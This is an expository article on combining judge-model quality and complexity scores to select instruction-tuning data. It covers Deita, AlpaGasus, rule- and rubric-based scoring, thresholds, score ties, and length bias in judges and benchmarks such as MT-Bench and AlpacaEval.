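# Combining judge-model scores to select instruction-tuning data

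## What is being selected, and what the judge scores

Instruction tuning is the further training of a pretrained language model on pairs of an instruction and a response to imitate. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it may follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning teaches it to answer. For each pair, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make each word of the response more probable, given the instruction and the preceding words. The procedure doesn't check the quality of the response, so the model is trained to imitate it whether it is right or wrong, terse or padded.

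Few developers write such pairs from scratch. Most gather them from public collections, in which other language models wrote many of the responses. The candidate examples make up the pool, the number of examples to keep is the budget, and the selected examples are the kept set. Developers often choose the kept set by prompting another language model, the judge model, to rate or rank the candidates. If the pool is too large for that, they train a smaller model, the scorer, to predict the judge's ratings with less computation.

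The sizes of pools and selected sets vary a good deal. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the Deita method, usually selected 6,000 examples from pools of 300,000 and 100,000. According to *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), most research stays near that scale, while widely used models often train on hundreds of thousands or millions of examples. That paper's experiments selected up to 2.5 million examples from pools of up to 5.8 million.

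### The selection problem

Liu and colleagues state the task formally. Let the pool be $X = \{x_1, \dots, x_n\}$, where each $x_i$ is one instruction with its response. A selection strategy $\pi$ picks a subset $S_\pi^{(m)}$ of size $m$, the budget. Let $Q$ be the performance of the model after training on that subset. The best strategy is then

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} Q\big(S_\pi^{(m)}\big).$$

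$Q$ is known only after a training run, and trying every subset is impossible because the number of ways to choose 6,000 examples from 300,000 has more than 12,000 digits. Developers therefore use a substitute for $Q$ that they can compute before training, usually a score for each example, and keep the examples that score highest. A scoring method is good to the extent that training on its top $m$ examples together gives a high $Q$.

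$Q$ also depends on what the model is for. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* that problems of moderate difficulty for the model may work best for mathematical reasoning, while hard examples that carry rare knowledge may work better for medical question answering. Their system, DataMaster, uses a language model to read the developer's request, inspect the pool and configure the selection accordingly.

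### Why developers select at all

One reason to select a subset of a pool is that pools contain bad answers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) reported in *AlpaGasus* that Alpaca, a popular collection of 52,000 examples with responses written by an OpenAI model, contains many incorrect or irrelevant responses. Pools also contain near-copies, which use up the budget and teach the model little. Training on fewer examples also saves money and time. Chen and colleagues kept about 9,000 of the Alpaca examples and cut the training time of a 7-billion-parameter model from 80 minutes to 14, though a random subset of that size would have saved the same time.

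The stronger claim is that a smaller set can give a better model. As Liu and colleagues gradually selected more data, performance first rose and then declined, which suggests that the remaining examples in their ranking were not useful. Zhou and colleagues compared subsets of 10,000 examples with the full pools they came from, across 18 combinations of model and pool in mathematics, medicine and code. The subset gave the better model in 12 of them.

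Despite these two results, an elaborate selection method may not be worth the computation it requires. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, many recently proposed methods did worse than random selection while using more computation, and some got worse when the pool grew. One comparatively simple method, which compares the internal representations that a pretrained model computes for each text, performed well across the settings tested. A fair test of a selection method therefore compares it with both a random subset of the same size and the full pool.

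### Quality, complexity and diversity

A quality score rates how good the response is, given its instruction, but definitions of quality differ. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026), in which GPT-4o rated samples of selected data, divides response quality into correctness, completeness and directness. Liu and colleagues start from the observation that people favour accurate, detailed and helpful responses. Both descriptions value accuracy, but directness tends to favour short answers, while detail tends to favour long ones. The wording of the judge's prompt can therefore influence the length of the highest-scoring answers, even if the judge is unbiased.

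A complexity score rates how demanding the instruction is. Some papers call this difficulty, though the two terms do not always mean the same thing. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) describes a complex instruction as one that covers several layers of a topic and requires detailed understanding and analysis. *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy* (Mirza, Weber and Küch, 2025) defines difficulty as how likely an average model is to get the example wrong. By that definition, a one-line number theory question can be difficult without looking complex, while a page of formatting requirements can look complex but be easy to satisfy.

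Instruction-following difficulty, the starting point of *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), is a measure that needs no judge. It divides the perplexity of the response given the instruction by the perplexity of the response alone. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts a text less accurately, so a larger ratio means the instruction helped the model less in predicting the response.

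Researchers disagree about whether difficult examples are the right ones to keep. *Rethinking Data Selection: The Importance of Coverage over Difficulty in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares subsets of difficult examples with random subsets, at sizes from 1% to 75% of the data. Its main experiments use three multiple-choice datasets, which are very different from open-ended chat.

Diversity is the range of topics, tasks and kinds of request that the kept set covers. Quality and complexity belong to a single example, so a judge model can read one pair and return two scores that, in principle, don't depend on what else is in the pool. Mirza and colleagues insist that diversity, by contrast, belongs only to a set. For example, two nearly identical requests to summarise the same article, both with excellent answers, each deserve a high quality score. A fixed score can't express what the second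 would add to the kept set, because it adds almost nothing if the first is already there but would be worth keeping if the first were missing.

For that reason, a developer cannot multiply diversity into the score as a third factor. The developer has to account for it during selection, either by comparing each candidate with the examples already kept or by dividing the pool into groups and taking some from each. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) says that how to measure quality, diversity and complexity accurately is "still a mystery".

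### Ways to combine the scores

Write $q(x)$ for the quality score of an example and $c(x)$ for its complexity score. Four ways of turning scores into a kept set recur in the literature:

- A gate keeps every example whose score reaches a threshold, $q(x) \ge \tau$, and drops the rest whatever their other scores; AlpaGasus is the founding case.
- A weighted sum ranks the pool by $w_1 q(x) + w_2 c(x)$, so a high score on one measure can make up for a low one on the other.
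- A product ranks the pool by $q(x) \cdot c(x)$, as Deita does, so a low score on either measure pulls the total down.
- A ranking followed by a diversity filter goes down the sorted pool from the top, skips any example too similar to one already kept, and stops when the budget is full.

The rule for combining scores can change which examples are selected, even when the judge's scores stay the same. Suppose one example scores 5 for quality and 1 for complexity, and another scores 3 for both. A gate that requires a quality score of at least 4 keeps the first and drops the second. A sum with equal weights ties them. A product gives the first 5 and the second 9, reversing their order by quality alone. Unlike the other rules, a gate also doesn't fix the number of examples kept, because the developer sets the threshold and the number that pass depends on the pool.

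Many pipelines chain these rules. Zhou and colleagues' DataMaster has four stages. The first selects the relevant subject area, and the second applies rules such as forbidden keywords or length limits. The third ranks what is left by a weighted sum of four signals from the model to be trained. In the fourth, a judge model rates the remaining examples on several criteria, and a second weighted sum picks the final set. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the gate with an arbitrary scoring function, which may be a judge's rating or a measure such as instruction-following difficulty.

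### Length bias and style bias

Length bias is the tendency of a judge or scorer to give longer text a higher score when it is no better. Style bias is the same tendency for surface features such as lists, headings, tone or citations. Longer text is often better, so a preference for it is not always bias. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports that training on the 4,000 longest worked solutions gave better reasoning models than training on the 4,000 shortest. However, the long solutions contained more redundant or noisy steps than those selected by the paper's own method. Their length partly reflected harder problems and partly padding.

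To show a length bias, an experimenter has to vary the length of a text while holding its merit constant. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, did this with 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information and put the rephrased copy before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. The sample is small and all three models are old, so these figures can't be used to predict how judges in 2026 behave. Length is still a concern in newer work. *MADS* (2026), which selects data using the activity of a model's neurons, found that the instructions it kept were longer on average than those kept by two rival methods. A regression that included both length and complexity still found a strong effect of complexity, which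 is evidence that the method does not merely pick long text.

These biases matter in selection because the model learns to imitate the answers that are kept. Suppose one in five answers in the pool uses a bulleted list, and the judge's bias toward lists means that half of those answers are kept, compared with one in eight of the others. Answers with lists then make up half of the kept set. The tuned model will tend to use lists far more often than if it had been trained on the whole pool, even though nobody set that as a goal.

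Zheng and colleagues found some evidence that a model can learn a manner of answering from little data. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on only 3,000 selected conversations. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, about the same as the 6.00 it reached with the full data, which had roughly 77 times as much text. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3 with the small set, but reached 47.1 with the full data. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a small set of good conversations quickly teaches a style that GPT-4 prefers. However, the untuned model largely lacked the ability to hold a conversation, so the comparison does not show how much of the MT-Bench gain came from style and how much from learning to converse.

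### The tests, and who scores them

MT-Bench is one of the two tests that papers on selection report most often. It has 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Each question has two turns, the second following up on the first. GPT-4 scores every answer out of 10, and the result is the average of the 160 scores. Zheng and colleagues checked this kind of grading against human experts. On first-turn answers, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 60% and 63%.

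In AlpacaEval, the model being tested and a fixed baseline model both answer 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). The win rate is the average of these probabilities. Early versions used a weaker baseline than the current one, GPT-4 Turbo, so win rates from different years are not comparable. GPT-4's win rate is 95.28% in Liu and colleagues' 2023 results and 23.6% in Dubois and colleagues' 2024 table.

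The raw win rate turned out to be easy to inflate. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model itself to be concise, its win rate fell from 50% to 22.9%, and when they told it to give as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. Their length-controlled version asks what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, with one term for the models, one for the difference in length and one for the instruction:

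$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{sd}} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

Here $m$ is the model under test, $b$ is the baseline, and $z_m$ and $z_b$ are their answers to the instruction $x$. The number $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of that instruction, and sd is the standard deviation of the length differences. Because tanh flattens out, each additional stretch of text counts for less. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the corrected win rate.

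After the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same two prompts. The correction also raised the models' rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. The corrected scores are still somewhat sensitive to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised one model's corrected win rate from 23% to 29% by changing only the requested length. The correction also doesn't address a judge's bias toward lists or its own writing, though Dubois and colleagues note that adding terms to the regression could. The MT-Bench average has no correction for length.

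Both tests thus rely on judge models, as selection itself does. If the judge that filters the data and the judge that grades the trained model both give higher scores to long or polished answers, this shared bias will make the selected data worse while raising the test score. Tests with newer judges work the same way. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) compares its models using GPT-5.1 or Qwen3-235B as the judge, with a prompt template from 2023. Zheng and colleagues themselves recommended pairing such tests with benchmarks like MMLU, where an answer is right or wrong regardless of its length.

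## Producing the quality and complexity scores

The simplest way to score a pool is direct scoring, in which the judge model reads one example at a time and returns a number. Liu and colleagues compared this with their own method, using two short prompts that asked for a score without reasons. For complexity, ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) read only the instruction and rated its difficulty and complexity from 1 to 10. For quality, it read the instruction and the response and rated the response's accuracy from 0 to 5, following AlpaGasus.

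Developers still use direct scoring. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini to rate each example from 1 to 10 for rarity, complexity, informativeness and overall quality. It then converts the overall rating to a six-level scale, where ratings of 1 to 4 become 0, ratings of 5 to 8 become 1 to 4 respectively, and ratings of 9 and 10 become 5.

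### Why tied scores are a problem

When ChatGPT rated examples one at a time, Liu and colleagues found that it tended to give them similar and excessively high scores. One of their illustrations starts from a request for a birthday wish for someone who loves animals. ChatGPT had rewritten the request several times to make it more complex, and the two scoring methods then rated four of the versions:

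| Version of the instruction | Direct scoring (1–10) | Ranked and scored together (1–6) |
|---|---|---|
| Write a birthday wish for an animal lover | 8 | 1 |
| Mention the specific type of animal the person loves | 8 | 2 |
| Much the same request in more elaborate words | 7 | 4 |
| Consider adding personal memories or details about the species | 8 | 6 |

The two scales differ, so an 8 in one column can't be compared with a 6 in the other, but we can compare how well each column separates the versions. Direct scoring used only two of its ten values, and the only distinction it made put the third version below the original. Scoring the versions together gave all four different scores. However, it scored the third version twice as high as the second, although the third asks for little more, so widely spread scores aren't necessarily accurate.

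Ties matter because selection depends on the order of the examples, and no formula can recover a difference that the scores don't show. If every example has the same complexity score, multiplying by it or adding it leaves the ranking by quality unchanged. Near-ties have almost the same effect. If complexity scores range from 7 to 8 and quality scores from 2 to 5, complexity can raise the product of the two scores by at most 14%, while quality can raise it by 150%, so the ranking mostly reflects quality. A gate has the same problem, because it must keep or drop all the examples that share a score. In the birthday case, a threshold of 8 would keep the simplest request and drop a more elaborate one.

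In Liu and colleagues' examples of quality scoring, ChatGPT gave 4.5 to all four versions of an answer about a book and to all four versions of some lines of poetry. If examples tie on both quality and complexity, something arbitrary, such as their order in the file, decides which ones are selected. Coarse scales make ties unavoidable in a large pool. With six levels and 300,000 examples, at least one level must hold 50,000 or more, over eight times a selection budget of 6,000.

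### How Deita builds its scorers

Deita avoids many of these ties by having the judge compare several versions of the same example and then training a scorer on the results. Liu and colleagues took 2,000 random examples from Alpaca as seeds. For complexity, they proceeded as follows:

1. ChatGPT rewrites the instruction to make it more complex. The prompts tell it to add a constraint, deepen the question, replace general concepts with specific ones or require more steps of reasoning. They limit each rewrite to 10 to 20 additional words.
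2. ChatGPT repeats this until it has rewritten the instruction five times, which gives six versions including the original.
3. ChatGPT reads all six versions in one prompt, then ranks and scores them. The scores run from 1 to 5, with 6 available for a question too complex for it to answer.
4. Liu and colleagues train LLaMA-1 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to predict the score from the instruction alone.

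The 2,000 seeds give six scored instructions each, or 12,000 in total. In conversations with several turns, the trained scorer rates each turn separately and adds up the scores, which favours long conversations. Ten simple turns that score 1.5 each add up to 15, while a single difficult request cannot score more than 6.

For quality, ChatGPT keeps the instruction fixed and rewrites the response five times to make it more helpful, relevant, deep, creative or detailed. The rewrites also tend to be longer. ChatGPT then scores all six responses together for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The scale again runs from 1 to 5, with 6 reserved for responses that cannot be improved. Another LLaMA-1 7B model learns to predict this score from the instruction and response together.

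Numbering the versions from 1 to 6 in the order ChatGPT wrote them isn't enough, because a rewrite can fail. In a tutorial for distilabel's reimplementation of Liu and colleagues' method, ChatGPT rewrites an answer that gives three tips for staying healthy. One new version announces three effective strategies but ends without naming any. The judge gave it a 2, while two versions that contained actual tips received a 4 and a 5. Numbering the versions could have trained the scorer to treat the empty answer as an improvement.

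The judge misses some failures. The poetry example calls for three new lines, but the highest-scoring version has nine. The book example calls only for a title, and the third version scores higher than the second despite leaving out the first half of the title given there. Direct scoring arguably did better on the book example, because its prompt covered only accuracy and the added praise for the book didn't make the answer more accurate.

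ChatGPT compares six versions of one request, but the developer needs to compare different requests, for example to know whether a request for a birthday greeting is more complex than one for a restaurant review. Only the wording of the scale connects scores from different prompts. The scorer learns from all 2,000 families of versions and may smooth out some inconsistencies, but its training data contain no direct comparisons between different tasks.

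Later methods have the judge score different examples together. *TACOS* (2025) attributes inflated scores partly to narrow scales and partly to rating examples one at a time. It first clusters the data, then has GPT-4 score examples in pairs. In Zhou and colleagues' DataMaster, the judge scores candidates in batches. Both methods compare real candidates, but an example's score may depend on which others the judge sees with it.

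### How the scorers produce fractional scores

A scorer trained on whole numbers could still produce many ties if it simply printed its most likely answer. The released scorers avoid this by using the probabilities of all six possible answers. According to hkust-nlp's *Model Card for Deita Quality Scorer*, the documentation published with the model, the code takes the scorer's raw outputs $z_1, \dots, z_6$ for the digits 1 to 6 as its next token. It converts them into probabilities that add up to one, and computes their weighted average:

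$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{6} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{6} k\,p_k.$$

The result is a fractional score between 1 and 6. Suppose the scorer gives one response a 60% probability of a 3 and a 40% probability of a 4, and gives another response 90% and 10%. The most likely score is 3 in both cases, but the weighted averages are 3.4 and 3.1. The model card for Deita's complexity scorer describes the same calculation, with only the user's instruction as input.

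Fractional scores make exact ties rare, so the developer can fill any budget without choosing arbitrarily between tied examples. Small differences in score may still be noise, since the scorer's probabilities may not reflect real differences between examples. Both model cards name a LLaMA-1 model with 13 billion parameters as the base, but Liu and colleagues' paper describes one with 7 billion, so anyone reproducing the method should check which model they have.

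### How well each score selects on its own

Liu and colleagues tested each score separately by keeping the 6,000 highest-scoring examples, training LLaMA-1 13B on them and evaluating the model on MT-Bench. Their strong pool has about 300,000 examples from the training data of leading open chat models. Their weak pool has 100,000 examples from older and more redundant collections, about half of them from Alpaca. Rating every example with ChatGPT was too expensive, so they tried direct scoring only on a random sample of 50,000 from each pool. They also ran their own scorers on these samples to make the comparison fairer.

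| How the 6,000 examples were chosen | Examples scored | Strong pool | Weak pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | none | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Deita complexity scorer | whole pool | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Deita quality scorer | whole pool | 6.19 | 5.67 |
| Number of topic and intention tags | whole pool | 6.18 | 4.98 |
| Instruction-following difficulty | whole pool | 5.91 | 2.46 |
| Perplexity of the response | whole pool | 4.06 | 1.89 |
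| Direct scoring of complexity | 50,000 | 5.16 | 4.87 |
| Deita complexity scorer | 50,000 | 5.73 | 5.29 |
| Direct scoring of quality | 50,000 | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| Deita quality scorer | 50,000 | 5.85 | 5.29 |

On the full pools, both Deita scorers beat random selection, by 0.35 to 0.43 points on the strong pool and 0.64 to 0.74 on the weak one. Liu and colleagues attribute the larger effect of quality scores on the weak pool to its many poor examples, which a good score can remove. The scorers' familiarity with the data may also have helped, since their training examples came from Alpaca. The perplexity-based measures did much worse on the weak pool. Liu and colleagues found that the examples with the highest perplexity typically had very short responses.

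The advantage is smaller on the 50,000-example samples. On the strong pool, selecting by complexity gives 5.73, slightly below random selection, and selecting by quality gives 5.85, practically equal to it. On the weak pool, both still beat random selection by 0.36 points. One likely reason is that the selection is less strict. Choosing 6,000 examples from 300,000 keeps the top 2%, while choosing them from 50,000 keeps the top 12%. Part of Deita's success therefore comes from having a scorer that needs little enough compute to run on the whole pool.

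Direct scoring did worse than random selection in all four tests, and worse than Deita's scorers on the same samples each time. These results favour Deita's method as a whole, but they don't show that scoring versions together caused the improvement, because the Deita rows use trained scorers and the direct rows use ChatGPT's own ratings. The quality criteria also differ. The direct prompt covers accuracy, and Deita's prompt adds depth, creativity and detail. A cleaner test would vary only whether the judge sees one version or six. The tables also give a single MT-Bench score for each selection, with no estimate of how much it would vary if the training were repeated, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

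### Scoring against explicit rules

Another way to get finer scores is to replace one overall rating with many narrower ones. *Rule-based Data Selection for Large Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) argues that scoring an example against several specific rules is easier than deciding its overall quality. The separate scores also show why an example was rated highly, and the developer can give some rules more weight than others.

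Choosing the rules is the difficult part. If six of ten rules reward clarity in different words, an average of the ten mostly measures clarity. *Selection of LLM Fine-Tuning Data Based on Orthogonal Rules* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing the scores the rules produce. GPT-4 writes 50 candidate rules from a description of the task and the data, and people review them. Llama3-8B-Instruct then rates a random batch of 10,000 examples against every rule. The ratings form a table $S$ with a row for each example and a column for each rule.

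The method picks ten rules with a determinantal point process, a way of randomly sampling sets that favours dissimilar items. Let $K = S^\top S$, so that each entry of $K$ measures how similar two columns of scores are. The probability that the sample includes a given set of rules depends on the determinant of the corresponding part of $K$. For two columns scaled to length one, with similarity $s$, this determinant is

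$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & s\\ s & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1 - s^2.$$

If $s$ is the similarity between two rules' scores, $1 - s^2$ is 0.96 when $s$ is 0.2 but only 0.19 when $s$ is 0.9, so the method seldom picks two rules that give nearly the same scores. Llama3 then rates every example in the pool against the ten chosen rules, and the average of those ratings becomes the example's score. The method selects examples at random, favouring those with high scores, which adds some variety.

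Li and colleagues first checked whether the rules bring the scores closer to human judgement. Five people rated 300 examples from each of four datasets, covering film reviews, medicine, mathematics and code. On the film reviews, the average score from a set of rules consistently had a smaller squared error against the human ratings than one overall rating from the same model. Sets of rules whose scores overlapped less were also more accurate. The error grew when the set had too few or too many rules, so they settled on ten. The human ratings are a more independent test than the GPT-4 comparisons used as the reference in the 2024 version of the work.

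They then selected 20,000 texts from a million and trained models on them. The table gives the average test scores in each field, as percentages:

| How the texts were chosen | Film reviews | Medicine | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 43.9 | 28.9 | 38.2 | 38.7 |
| One overall rating | 51.1 | 29.2 | 38.9 | 45.9 |
| Four fixed rules written by people | 47.7 | 28.5 | 38.2 | 43.1 |
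| Ten rules that GPT-4 wrote to be uncorrelated | 50.9 | 29.4 | 39.2 | 43.2 |
| Ten rules chosen by comparing their scores | 53.5 | 31.6 | 40.8 | 48.6 |

The ten chosen rules beat the overall rating by 1.9 to 2.7 points, but using rules didn't help in general. The four fixed rules did worse than the overall rating in every field, and the rules that GPT-4 wrote to be uncorrelated did about as well as it in three fields and worse in code. The gain depended on having rules that suited the task and measured different things. The pool was raw text, mostly from the web, rather than instructions with responses, so the size of the gain may not carry over to instruction tuning.

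More recent methods often use a separate list of criteria, or rubric, for each task or question. In DataMaster, a language model writes a weighted rubric for each request. The rubric might give the most weight to factual accuracy for medical knowledge and to logical rigour for mathematics. DataMaster beat the fixed selection methods in 16 of 18 settings, and its calls to the language model cost less than US$5 per selection task on average. However, the rubric is only the last of its four stages, so this result doesn't show how much the rubric contributed.

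*RubricHub* (2026) uses rubrics to choose among several answers to the same question. Several models write candidate answers, and a judge checks each one against weighted criteria. An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total. The method drops answers below a threshold and keeps the best of the rest. Ten yes-or-no criteria of equal weight allow eleven different scores, and unequal weights allow more, so even simple judgements can separate the candidates.

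For coding agents, a rubric can also capture how the agent worked. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a system that selected training data by scoring the agent's behaviour in records of its work. This data worked significantly better than data selected only by whether the final code passed its tests. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), a model trained with rubrics selected records of real coding sessions. Training on these records improved a coding agent, while training on a random set of the same size did not. Neither comparison includes a judge that gives one overall rating.

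*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares a single overall rating with rubrics, though in reinforcement learning, where the score is the training reward. With o3-mini as the judge, models trained on a single rating and on rubrics written by o3-mini both scored 58.8 on the paper's general test. Rubrics written by people raised the score to 61.0. On the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, the untrained model had a win rate of 28.2%. Training on the single rating lowered it to 26.9%, while the two kinds of rubric gave 28.2% and 28.0%. On the general test, dividing the judgement into criteria therefore helped little unless the criteria were good.

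Rules also take more computation to apply. Scoring both answers in a pair against 100 safety rules takes 200 ratings, so *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) trains a model to pick the five rules that matter most for each prompt. A small scorer can reduce the computation further. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains small models on GPT-4o's yes-or-no verdicts for each criterion, much as Deita trains its scorers on ChatGPT's ratings. One method it tests uses the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" instead of its written verdict, which gives a fractional score for each criterion.

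## Setting a threshold: selection by gate

AlpaGasus is the simplest case of selection by gate, because it uses one score and one threshold, with no diversity filter.

### How AlpaGasus selects

Chen and colleagues showed ChatGPT one example at a time and asked it to rate the response on a single property, accuracy, from 0 to 5. The prompt asked for the score on the first line and an explanation below it, so ChatGPT generated the score before any reasons. They used a histogram of the scores to pick a threshold of 4.5, which kept 9,229 of the 52,002 Alpaca examples, or 17.75%.

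Chen and colleagues had few other thresholds to choose from. ChatGPT scored in half points, so the next threshold down was 4.0, which kept about 39,000 examples. Some 30,000 examples, more than half of the pool, had a score of exactly 4.0, so no threshold could have kept 15,000 or 25,000. When they used Claude 2 as the judge instead, it scored in whole points, which left even fewer options.

A gate at 4.5 drops some accurate but brief answers and keeps some flawed ones, even though the judge is prompted to rate only accuracy. Chen and colleagues also rated Dolly, a collection of 15,000 examples written by people. In Dolly, a correct one-sentence definition of a bicameral legislature scored 4.0, and the judge's explanation included a request for additional information. A list of exactly seven crops grown in California met a request for at least seven but also scored 4.0, with the comment that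 California grows many others. In the Alpaca data, a list of soft drinks that named milkshakes twice scored 4.5.

### How well the smaller set worked

Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the kept set and on the full pool, using the same training script. They compared the models on 730 instructions from the Koala, Vicuna, WizardLM and Self-Instruct test sets. GPT-4 scored each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time, because judges tend to favour one position. A model won the comparison if it won both times, or won once and drew once. If each model won once, the comparison was a tie.

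The models trained on the kept set did better on all four test sets at both sizes. They also beat models trained on 9,000 random Alpaca examples, so the benefit didn't come just from training on less data. The comparison did not include models trained on the 9,000 examples with the longest responses, which would have shown how much of the benefit came from length.

The looser gate, which kept 39,000 examples, was less useful. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on them beat the model trained on the full pool on Koala and WizardLM, but not on the other two test sets. Random draws of 3,000 and 6,000 from the strict gate's 9,229 examples gave weaker models than all 9,229 did, although about 6,000 were enough to match the full pool.

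Three people also compared the 13-billion-parameter models on 160 of the instructions, 40 from each test set, and a majority vote determined each result. The model trained on the kept set won 63 comparisons, tied 64 and lost 33. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that wide among the 96 comparisons that weren't ties would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. This is useful support because human readers don't share GPT-4's particular preferences, though they may have their own bias towards polished answers.

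The benchmark results are more mixed. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, DROP tests reading comprehension, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Model and training data | BBH | DROP | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, random 9,000 | 31.89 | 25.88 | 11.59 | 36.93 |
| 7B, kept by the gate | 33.76 | 26.03 | 12.20 | 38.78 |
| 7B, full pool | 33.01 | 25.87 | 11.69 | 40.86 |
| 13B, random 9,000 | 38.60 | 33.40 | 15.24 | 44.98 |
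| 13B, kept by the gate | 38.92 | 34.40 | 15.86 | 46.12 |
| 13B, full pool | 38.67 | 33.84 | 15.74 | 47.89 |

The gate beat random selection on every benchmark at both model sizes, but several of the gaps are tiny. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the difference between 11.59 and 12.20 is a single problem. The clearest difference from training on the full pool is on MMLU, where models trained on the smaller set scored about two points lower at both sizes (38.78 against 40.86 for the 7B model). Overall, AlpaGasus gave better chat answers than the full-pool models, with roughly equal reasoning scores and somewhat lower knowledge scores.

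### The loss of coding examples

Chen and colleagues also compared the models on each of the 29 skills in the WizardLM test set. The 7-billion-parameter model matched or beat the full-data model on 22 of them but had no advantage on the other seven, which included code generation.

To find out why, they searched the Alpaca data for the names of four programming languages. Only 85 of the 718 examples that contained one had passed the gate. The gate had dropped 88.16% of these coding examples, compared with 82.25% of the whole pool. They concluded that selection needs to keep the categories of training data balanced.

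If coding examples had passed the gate at the overall rate, about 127 would have survived instead of 85. The lower pass rate for code therefore accounts for only about 42 of the 633 lost examples, and the small size of the kept set accounts for the rest. A developer who needs a skill that is rare in the pool can lose most of the relevant examples even if every subject passes at the same rate.

### Why a threshold doesn't transfer

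Single gates are still in use. *FineInstructions* (2026) turns pretraining documents into instruction-answer pairs and keeps those that a small judge model rates 4 or higher out of 5. But what a score of 4 indicates can differ greatly between judges.

The filter for the audio model *Bagpiper* (2026) keeps examples whose average score on five criteria is above 3. With Qwen3-235B-A22B as the judge, about 75% of the pool passed. With GPT-OSS-120B, the whole pool passed, because even the lower quartile of its scores was 4.75. A developer who changes the judge therefore has to choose the threshold again.

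High scores also make it hard to tell answers apart. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested judges on pairs of answers already labeled with GPT-4's preference. On a scale of 1 to 5, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored the preferred answer strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs. Counting ties as correct raises the figure to 92.6%, so the judge gave both answers the same score in 42.5% of pairs. The scores also changed with the random seed, so an example near the threshold may pass on one run and fail on the next.

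Chen and colleagues suggested a larger scale as a remedy for coarse scores. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, tested how much this helps. Three judges scored 15,406 answers in several formats, including scales of 1 to 5 and 0 to 100. On the 0 to 100 scale, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible values, and most of their scores were multiples of five.

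Counting the values used still overstates the detail, because some are very rare. Gondara and colleagues therefore calculated an effective number of levels,

$$D_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2},$$

where $p_k$ is the share of examples with score $k$. The sum is the probability that two random examples tie, so $D_2$ is the number of equally used levels that would produce as many ties. The 100-point scale was worth 7.0 to 9.9 levels and the five-point scale 3.3 to 4.2. In AlpaGasus, the examples that scored 4.0 made up about 57% of the pool, and $0.57^2$ is already 0.32. Its eleven possible scores were therefore worth about three levels at most.

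A longer scale thus gives the developer a few more thresholds to choose from, but far fewer than its length suggests. Gondara and colleagues also trained models on data selected with each format and found that none was reliably better, though their experiment could have missed small differences. Their judges always printed a single verdict. Deita instead averages the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, which largely avoids this shortage of thresholds.

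### Requiring all scores or any score

When each example has several scores, a developer can set a threshold for each one. An AND rule keeps an example only if it passes every gate, while an OR rule keeps it if it passes at least one. If all $k$ gates use the same threshold $\tau$, the rules depend only on the lowest or the highest score:

$$\text{AND: } \min(q_1, \dots, q_k) \ge \tau, \qquad \text{OR: } \max(q_1, \dots, q_k) \ge \tau.$$

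The size of the kept set depends on how strongly the scores are correlated. Suppose each of five gates passes 80% of the pool. If the scores are independent, the AND rule keeps $0.8^5$, or 33%, and the OR rule keeps more than 99.9%. If all five scores rank the examples identically, both rules keep 80%. Scores from one judge are usually partly correlated, so the result tends to lie between these two cases. The developer can find the exact number by counting the kept examples before training.

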